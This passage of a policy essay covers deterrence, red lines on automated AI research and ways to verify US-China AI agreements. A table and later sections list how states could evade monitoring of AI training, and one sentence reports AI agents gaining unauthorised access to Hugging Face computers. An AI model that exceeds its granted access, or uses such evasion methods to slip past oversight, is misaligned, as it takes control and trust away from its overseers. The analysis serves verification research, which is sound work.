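Having time to check again would help a great deal. If one alarm puts the chance of a crossing at 30%, a second, independent reading of the same quality would raise it to about 77% if it also gave an alarm, or lower it to about 9% if it didn't. A government that struck only after two alarms in a row would avoid nine-tenths of the mistaken strikes it would make after one, but would delay action in a fifth of the genuine cases. The dispute over whether a recursion takes days or months therefore matters more than most of the others. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that it takes months, a government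 can check twice, and MAIM becomes considerably safer. If it takes a week, the government has to decide on the first alarm alone.

However, the second reading has to be independent of the first. In 1949, air filters, rainwater and sound recordings provided separate evidence of the same explosion, so an error in one would not have caused an error in the others. Two AI indicators that both rely on counts of a rival's chips would tend to be wrong together, so the second would add little.

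### Automated research as a red line

Intelligence recursion is the most specific trigger that defenders of MAIM have offered. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state engineering the next generation by themselves. Anthropic measures how much of its AI research its model Claude does, which now gives some public evidence of how near one company is to that.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, so the company is well short of full automation. Anthropic also produced these figures itself, using its own models to make the ratings. A foreign government would have to trust both Anthropic's honesty and its models' judgement, or obtain its internal records.

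Suppose a government made 90% on this index its red line. If the share kept rising by about four points a month, it would reach 90% around the end of 2027. But new technologies often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. An S-curve through the same two readings would reach 90% in early 2027, most of a year sooner, and two readings aren't enough to tell which curve is right. Even at 90%, a supervisor might still review every result, or people might still choose which questions to study, and whether that counted as recursion would depend on details the index doesn't measure.

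The index rose a long way in six months, which suggests that an approaching recursion could be visible for some time if developers kept publishing such figures. But Anthropic could stop publishing them, and a government laboratory that expected sabotage at 90% would have no reason to start.

AI researchers are divided about such lines. In the interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. For instance, a limit on compute for AI-run experiments would be easy to state, but a laboratory could obey it and still automate its research efficiently, or exceed it harmlessly with wasteful experiments. Another participant noted that some intelligence already goes into ordinary tools such as compilers, which turn code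 into machine instructions, so the definition of self-improvement is unclear. A former researcher at a leading laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", presumably because a fixed rule ignores context but is hard to argue away.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment would give one side total control. If so, a state needs to keep up and be able to absorb harm, rather than detect a crossing. He therefore proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely, and make their infrastructure and societies more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to deter conflict.

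Resilience has a clear advantage over MAIM, because a false alarm does little harm when the planned response is better protection. But two parts of Mazarr's plan conflict, since he wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI and also suggests hiding and dispersing American AI infrastructure. If China did the same, each side would know less about the other and have more reason to fear the worst. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state could see a rival's heavy fortification of its data centres as a drastic escalation. And if a recursion produced a sudden leap, a society that had prepared for gradual change might not have time to adapt.

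### Showing a capability and hiding it

A state that has built a powerful AI faces the opposite problem, because it may want its rivals to know. In 1945 the United States could show the world that it had an atomic bomb without revealing the design. An AI developer has no comparable demonstration. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone can check the model but also use it. If it publishes test scores, rivals can dispute them or attribute them to the software used to run the tests. It could let a foreign government run supervised tests, but the visitors would learn a good deal about the model.

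The developer could instead show a result without sharing the model. It might break into a system that everyone thought was secure, or publish a proof that mathematicians had failed to find. Outsiders could check either one. But a break-in would alert the victim to the flaw, and a proof would show skill in mathematics without settling whether the model had military uses. Rivals also couldn't rule out that people had done most of the work.

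In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long use American practice in the Cold War to study when states reveal or hide secret military capabilities. Revealing a capability may deter an adversary, but it also gives the adversary a chance to find a defence. Green and Long argue that the decision depends on how well the adversary could respond and on whether the state has other ways to achieve the same effect. A state should hide a capability that is unique and easy to counter, and can reveal one that it could replace.

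For AI, this suggests that a state could give up some of a model's output more easily than the model itself. If the model had found one serious flaw in a rival's software, the state would want to keep it secret. If it had found hundreds, the state could reveal a few to prove the model's strength and keep the rest secret. The rival would then repair those few and probably search harder for the others, but it would have learned that the model was real.

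Under MAIM, a state has reason to look weaker than it is until it has secured its advantage, because a convincing demonstration would invite sabotage. Once its system is powerful enough to protect it, the state may want to look as strong as possible. A rival that sees no demonstration therefore can't tell whether the state has nothing to show or is waiting. Concealment also weakens the indicator in the numerical example. When the indicator detects 80% of crossings, the absence of an alert lowers the estimated chance of a crossing from 5% to about 1.2%. If the builder hid its work well enough to halve the detection rate, the absence of an alert would lower that chance only to about 3.4%.

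### Proving restraint

A state that intends no harm has an even harder task, because it has to prove what it won't do. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might reassure rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage from AI to threaten their survival. They call that use "trampling". They stress that such an advantage may not be possible, but a rival that feared it might still start a preventive war.

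Diplomats usually make a promise credible by attaching a penalty for breaking it. Patell and Guest see two problems with this when the prize is overwhelming power. The first, which they call the power-shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to matter today may look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. The second, the type-shift problem, is that leaders change, or change their minds, so a sincere promise from one government is weak evidence of what the next would do with an advantage no state has ever had.

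Money a state spends now to show good intentions is weak evidence that it has them. Suppose a peaceful state would gain 10 units from avoiding a preventive war, and an aggressive one would gain 100 because it could then dominate everyone. The aggressive state would pay any amount that the peaceful state would pay to look peaceful. A public pledge is also weak evidence, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state would have less to fear from foreign opinion.

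Patell and Guest see more promise in arrangements such as escrow, in which a state would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its word. But the assets would have to be worth more than the advantage, which may be impossible. A state could also try to make trampling technically impossible, for instance by building only AI systems that reliably refuse to help with it. But developers don't know how to guarantee such refusals, and a system that refused might still help build a successor that didn't.

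The rival would also have to check both that the AI systems it knows about can't or won't help with trampling and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. The second check might require it to track large amounts of compute across the whole United States. In nuclear monitoring, a seismic network that detects nothing is good evidence that nobody has set off a large explosion. An AI developer could build a powerful system without producing any comparable signal.

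Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one. A modest gesture might be enough to keep such a rival from choosing war. Patell and Guest suggest measures such as steady diplomacy and rules requiring AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, and think several of these might work together even if none would work alone.

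In the earlier example, a missed crossing was five times as bad for the rival as a mistaken strike, so the rival would strike if its suspicion exceeded 17%. If a gesture persuaded it that an American lead would be only twice as bad as a mistaken strike, that threshold would rise to 33%, and a 30% suspicion would no longer lead to a strike. The rival would have to believe that the gesture reflected the American government as a whole. Chinese military researchers tended to treat the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as part of American state power, so a pledge by Washington that left out the companies might not reassure Beijing.

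### When better information makes a race riskier

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes an exception to the cases so far, in which better information seemed to help both sides. The paper presents a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and decides how much care to take over safety, though more care slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the less care it took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster that harms everybody.

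Each team has skill *c*, between 0 and *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader, whose safety level is *s*, is ahead by *Δ*. If the weaker team lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s* on average. If it cuts its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, it overtakes the leader and gets nearly *s* − *Δ*. It will let the leader win only if *s* is no greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader lowers its safety to *Δ*/*e*. With *e* at 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same *e* and a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can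 take every precaution and still win.

Teams that know nothing about their own skill or their rival's behave more carefully. Each balances the small gain in its chance of winning against the damage to its own AI, and settles on a safety level of *μ*/2*e*, or 1 if that is smaller. Solving the two-team game for two sets of values gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 |
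|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's skill | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In both columns, the teams are safest when they know nothing. But real developers know something about their own models, so the more useful comparison is between the last two rows. There, learning about the rival makes disaster more likely in the first column but less likely in the second, because a team with a comfortable lead finds out that it has room to be careful.

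The model is a warning about close races in particular. If Washington and Beijing learned that their best laboratories were only weeks apart, each might press its developers to cut safety work. Even accurate estimates that put China a few months behind could have that effect. Measurements that showed a wide gap might calm the leader, but the trailing state might then be more inclined towards sabotage, which the model leaves out.

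The teams in the model also cannot bargain or check each other's precautions, so on discovering a close race they can only respond by taking fewer precautions. Two governments that could verify each other's safety work and progress might instead agree to slow down together.

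## Monitoring agreements that do not depend on an event

Two governments that agreed to slow AI development would need to check each other's compliance without waiting for a revealing event. Arms control has often worked this way. States declare what they have, inspectors count it repeatedly, and a violation shows up as a mismatch between the declaration and the count. Negotiators could apply the same method to chips, data centres and training runs.

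### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how well this accounting has worked over more than fifty years of nuclear agreements. Under the non-proliferation treaties, inspectors can check declared nuclear material themselves, but they depend heavily on tips that national intelligence agencies volunteer to find undeclared plants. Under the stricter arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side reported the number, type and location of its treaty-limited weapons. The other side checked these reports using satellites, radar that tracked missile test flights, and visits on which inspectors mostly took simple measurements.

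Baker found no known major failure in the strongest widely used monitoring system for each type of treaty. Those systems faced only a few known attempts at serious violations, such as developing a banned type of missile, and detected them all. Weaker systems did worse. An earlier IAEA system, which concentrated on sites that states had declared, repeatedly failed to find secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the agency's powers.

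This record may slightly overstate the inspectors' success, since undetected violations cannot be counted. It has also become less clear since Baker wrote. If the American accusation about Lop Nur is right, the test-ban network recorded a Chinese test in 2020 but could not identify it as one.

Baker is hopeful about monitoring one activity, the training of AI models on thousands of specialised chips. Companies would fear that inspectors might expose their data and software, but nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear energy sites are, and Washington and Moscow even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as the nuclear inspections states already accept, or less. Governments also built their strongest systems on weaker ones, as when the Americans and Soviets inspected each other's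 intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments could extend quickly.

The argument depends on preparation, above all on developing ways to check chips without revealing what they compute. It also covers only large training runs, not a few weeks of reinforcement learning on a couple of hundred chips or a better harness.

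### Ten methods and whose consent they need

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect an unauthorised training run or data centre, and at least one way to evade each. A government can use five without the rival's permission. Three need the rival to admit inspectors, and two need the countries that make advanced chips to agree on rules for the hardware.

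| Method | Whose consent it needs | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Nobody's | Build underground, or pump waste heat into a large body of water |
| Whistleblowers | Nobody's | Impose secrecy and keep the team small |
| Energy monitoring | Nobody's | Mask the power use, or put the data centre in a power station |
| Customs data | Nobody's | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
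| Financial intelligence | Nobody's | Buy through shell companies |
| Data-centre inspections | The rival's | Hide chips, or falsify the logs |
| Chip-factory inspections | The rival's | Hide manufacturing capacity |
| Inspections of AI developers | The rival's | Conceal code, or do the work in an unregistered organisation |
| Chip location tracking | Chip-making countries' | Alter the chip, or fake its location |
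| Chip-based reporting | Chip-making countries' | Alter the chip's firmware, or spread training over many sites |

Wasil and colleagues recommend combining several methods so that each can cover gaps in the others. Satellites might miss an underground data centre, for example, but customs officers could still notice the chips being shipped to it. Combining methods cannot cover a gap that all ten share, though. Wasil and colleagues leave the detection of unauthorised use of a model to future research, so none of the ten directly addresses a state that improves a finished model's harness or gives the model more computation for each task.

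### Registers of chips and data centres

A register would record each advanced AI chip's identifying number, owner and location. Inspectors could compare the register with the chips they found on site, much as IAEA inspectors check the numbered seals on containers of nuclear material. They could also check production, because only a few plants can make the most advanced chips, and the number of lithography machines (which print the circuits) in a plant limits how many chips it could have made. The number of chips produced and imported, minus those exported and scrapped, should equal the number in registered data centres.

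Even a small error in counting chips could matter. Suppose a country has a million H100s and its accounts are accurate to 1%, so 10,000 could be missing without anyone noticing. Running at 35% of peak speed, those chips could repeat GPT-4's training run in about 70 days. The IAEA can use 8 kilograms of missing plutonium as a threshold because a bomb needs roughly that much, but nobody can name a number of chips that will stay significant as training methods improve.

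Governments would also be starting late, because advanced chips are already in use without tracking hardware. Wasil and colleagues suggest that states might have to retrofit these chips or phase them out. Export records will cover less of China's supply as it makes more of its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was building its own "chip stack", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

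Even a perfect list of chip locations would not show who was using the chips. Chinese companies can rent computing power in foreign data centres, and on 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules to restrict this. An agreement would need the rental records as well as the serial numbers. A complete register would still not show whether a chip was serving customers or improving a model.

### Checking what a site computes

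IFP describes four technologies that could answer that question. The simplest is metering. Devices attached to a data centre's existing equipment record limited data, such as its power use, and analysts infer the type of work from it. Chips training one large model tend to work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, whereas demand from customers varies through the day. Metering would be worse at detecting reinforcement learning, because a model attempting practice problems does much the same work as one answering customers.

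Secure mechanisms inside the chips could also support a claim about how someone had used them, without revealing the data. Nvidia already sells a feature called Confidential Computing, and IFP thinks a more robust version could do this. Chips could also report forbidden uses automatically. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards whose firmware and drivers detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slowed it down. By 2022 miners had software that restored the speed. A state would have more money and a stronger motive than the miners to get around such controls.

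In a spot check, an automatic system would re-run a small sample of a data centre's declared work to see whether the results matched. Suppose, for illustration, that a site logs its work in hourly blocks, the system re-runs 1% of them at random, and any false entry fails the check. To disguise a 90-day training run as permitted work, the site would have to falsify 2,160 blocks, and its chance of escaping every check would be less than one in a billion. If it disguised an 18-hour fine-tuning job, it would escape 83% of the time (0.99¹⁸). A higher sampling rate would catch more short jobs, but would use more computing power to re-run legitimate work. Spot checks would also miss any work done on undeclared chips.

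The fourth idea is an AI inspector that both sides would trust to read a developer's confidential files, give a minimal answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and then lose its memory of what it read. It could in principle examine post-training and harnesses, which the other three technologies mostly cannot. But each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with it, and that the developer had shown it everything.

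None of these technologies is ready. IFP reports that most of the promising ones have no working prototype, and that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on the problem. It proposes a contest in which each team would run real AI work on a small cluster drawing less than a megawatt (roughly 700 H100s), make mock agreements with the others, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. American and Chinese scientists could run such a trial together, much as American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988.

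IFP also wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund prototypes. Its predecessor, ARPA, did the same in Project Vela, which developed ways to monitor the 1963 treaty against most nuclear tests. The Vela satellite that detected the unexplained flash of 1979 came out of that work. The physicists on Project Vela, however, knew that what they were trying to detect would produce light, sound and fallout.

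### Inspectors on site

Inspectors inside a data centre could match serial numbers, read the logs, look for tampering, and check the records of large training runs. At a developer's offices, they could check which code the company was running and how it tested its models. Nuclear and chemical treaties offer several ways to arrange such visits. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. The earlier START I allowed inspectors to monitor certain plants continuously, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection at short notice.

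If a country had 500 AI data centres and inspectors chose 18 a year at random, each site would have a 3.6% chance of a visit that year. Inspectors would do better if they chose sites using other evidence. Even then, a laboratory that had fine-tuned a model three weeks earlier would have no equipment to hide, and inspectors would have to find the run in the laboratory's own logs.

Developer inspections are the most useful way to catch post-training and software changes, and also the most intrusive. An inspector who understands a new training method well enough to judge whether it breaks an agreement may understand it well enough to copy it. Wasil and colleagues suggest limited access, which would let inspectors confirm, without seeing what the chips were working on, that nobody was carrying out an unauthorised training run. That protects secrets, but it hides much of what inspectors would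 need to see to detect a better harness.

### Power, networks and people

Energy monitoring needs less access. An agency might obtain grid data by spying, or the parties might agree to install meters. Analysts who know how much electricity reaches a site can estimate its computing capacity, with the uncertainties shown in the 100-megawatt example. Wasil and colleagues think such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. The 224 chips that the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3.1's extra reinforcement learning would draw about 325 kilowatts, which would be hard to distinguish from the power used by offices and factories.

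Network limits address a different weakness, which is that a state might divide a large run among many small sites. Chips training one model must constantly exchange results, so an agreement could cap how many chips may connect to one another, and networking cards could report a breach. Better methods of distributed training would make this cap less effective by reducing the data that distant sites need to exchange. Work that divides into separate tasks, such as trying out many harnesses at once, already needs little traffic between sites.

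An employee can report things that no meter records, such as a new training method or a secret model's test scores. Mordechai Vanunu's disclosures about Israel's nuclear programme show how much one insider can reveal. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards, legal protection and anonymous reporting. They point to an American programme that pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three whistleblowers shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' money at the investment bank Merrill Lynch. Regular interviews would help where a government might otherwise stop staff from contacting anyone.

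American law has started to protect whistleblowers. California's SB 53 covers employees who reasonably believe that automated AI research creates a catastrophic danger, and a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 would strengthen protection nationally. Neither would protect a Chinese engineer who warned Washington or an American who warned Beijing. Whistleblowers may also become scarcer as AI systems take over more of the research. Rivals would most want to hear about a laboratory that had fully automated its work, but fewer people would need to know about it.

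### How long detection might take

Some of these methods would eventually expose a hidden project, but a government also needs to know how soon. The figures here are illustrative, because nobody has measured how well these methods detect secret AI work. Suppose a rival starts a hidden project and four independent channels, such as satellites, energy data, customs records and whistleblowers, each have a 5% chance of revealing it in any month. The chance that all four still miss it after *t* months is 0.95^(4*t*). METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, so the table compares the chance of detection with the growth of a measure that doubles at that rate. The last column uses IFP's slower estimate of seven months.

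| Months since the project began | Chance of detection so far | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 3 | 46% | 1.7× | 1.3× |
| 4 | 56% | 2× | 1.5× |
| 6 | 71% | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| 12 | 91% | 8× | 3.3× |

The monitors would probably find the project within a year, but half the time they would need more than about three and a half months. If progress continued at the faster rate, the project's models could by then complete tasks nearly twice as long as at the start. The increase would be larger if AI systems were speeding up the research. To have a 90% chance of finding the project within three months, the monitors would need either about a 17.5% chance of detection a month from each of the four channels, or 15 independent channels at 5% each.

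Assuming that the four channels are independent is generous, because a state that builds underground beside its own power station defeats both satellites and energy monitoring. If all four channels always succeeded or failed together, the chance of detection would fall to 14% after three months and 46% after a year. Investigators would also have to rule out false leads while looking for the real site. If each channel wrongly flagged each of 50 innocent sites in 1% of months, the four channels together would produce an average of two false leads a month.

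The chance of detecting a project depends as much on how long it takes as on the quality of the monitoring. If a project began with 18 months of building a data centre, the same four channels would have a better than 97% chance of finding it before the first chip was running. They would have about a 13% chance of finding a 21-day reinforcement-learning run, and less in practice, since a small run inside an ordinary building is harder to notice. An engineer could improve a harness in an afternoon, and the chance of detecting that would be close to zero.

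### Moving the red line earlier

The main argument for drawing red lines earlier is that a rival can observe the production of advanced chips, and their concentration in data centres, better than it can observe automated research. MIRI suggests drawing the lines at one of these two stages, both of which come long before a model exists. It acknowledges that this would mean deterring advanced AI development altogether, which would delay some of its other benefits.

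A limit on chip production would require monitoring only a few places, because few plants can make the chips. But it would not cover the chips countries already have, which become more useful each year as software improves. It would also harm ordinary customers most, since the plants that make chips for secret laboratories make the same chips for hospitals, banks and weather forecasters.

A threshold based on cluster size is more flexible, because governments can register the clusters above it and let most of their owners carry on. MIRI has since drafted a treaty that would require registration above the equivalent of 16 H100s, or two ordinary eight-chip servers. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $480,000, and the servers would draw about 23 kilowatts. Many university departments and small companies would have to register. The burden on them, and on inspectors, would depend on the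 paperwork, the inspections and any limits that followed. The inspectors' workload could be very large, since they would have to visit thousands of harmless sites or learn to ignore most of them.

The low limit makes sense if the aim is to leave developers very little room below it. Sixteen H100s running for a year at 35% of peak speed perform about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, so repeating GPT-4's training run would take them more than a century. But a developer could match GPT-4 without repeating that run. If the compute needed to match it has fallen threefold a year since 2023, sixteen chips would need a little over four years. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, they would need about six weeks, if the model fitted in their memory. Governments no longer worry about GPT-4, but the same arithmetic will later apply to the models they worry about now.

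Even a 16-chip limit would not stop small improvements to an existing model. The Allen Institute's preference training of Tülu 405B used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about a day, again ignoring memory. A state could also scatter a hundred such clusters, although it would need good distributed training methods to combine them.

IFP prefers narrower limits than MIRI. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools to slow, or "pace", automated AI research. In response, IFP proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and encouraging any company that crosses one to move chips and staff into safety work or ordinary products. This would cost the rest of the economy much less than MIRI's approach, but governments would have to verify what companies were doing with their chips, which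 they cannot yet do reliably. IFP concedes that without better verification, pacing could turn into "a euphemism for pausing". MIRI's approach is more practical to monitor with today's tools, but a government would choose it only if it feared the technology enough to accept the economic cost.

### Promises made in 2026

Governments and companies have agreed to much less than either plan would require. Leading American AI companies have pledged to let outside evaluators work inside them, and METR's report on its 11 weeks at Anthropic shows how useful this can be. A foreign government could learn from such reports that an American company was speeding up. But it could not check evidence the company had withheld, and it would have no reason to think that every laboratory had admitted evaluators. Washington would learn nothing from these pledges about laboratories in China.

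American companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. It might improve their conduct and help Washington learn more about them. But Beijing would have to take the word of the companies and an American administration, and a voluntary promise doesn't compel a company to admit that it has fallen short. IFP wants Congress to let CAISI place its own staff inside the companies. That would give Washington independent information, though China would probably regard CAISI's findings as the claims of a rival government.

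The United States and China reached their main agreement at the September 2026 summit in Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. They agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither quoted passage defines an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether "incident" covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel.

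VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gives two specialists' views on which incidents might trigger the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that one trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree when to tell each other.

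American law does not yet require enough disclosure of AI incidents. According to IFP, neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If the victim of such a break-in were Chinese, Beijing might discover it well before Washington knew which American company was responsible.

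The channel would be most useful in that kind of emergency. A prompt call could persuade the other side that a break-in was an accident, especially if the caller supplied logs and helped to stop it. But the channel could not show that a rival was keeping to a limit. A government hiding a powerful model would have no reason to call unless the model caused damage abroad, and perhaps not even then, because reporting an escape would also reveal what the model could do. So months without a call would be almost no evidence of how advanced either country's models were.

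Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. If the dialogue also led their experts to agree on the same tests and rules for running them, each government could more easily interpret the other's published scores, though a shared test would not show that a country had submitted its best model.

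The Shenzhen meeting produced broader but less detailed promises than September's. China's president, Xi Jinping, called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody announced what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent said that the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.

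That promise would be very hard to verify. An outsider who saw a missile launch could not tell whether an officer had made the decision, approved a machine's recommendation without reading it, or played no part. Inspectors could read the software and the operating procedures if a military let them, but engineers could change either afterwards without visibly changing the weapon.

The two countries were also still competing over the technology that any monitoring would cover. The American rules on renting chips came out three days before the summit, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". IFP suggests using the dialogue more modestly, to write joint guidelines for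 managing a sudden rise in AI ability and to prepare the verification measures a later agreement would need.
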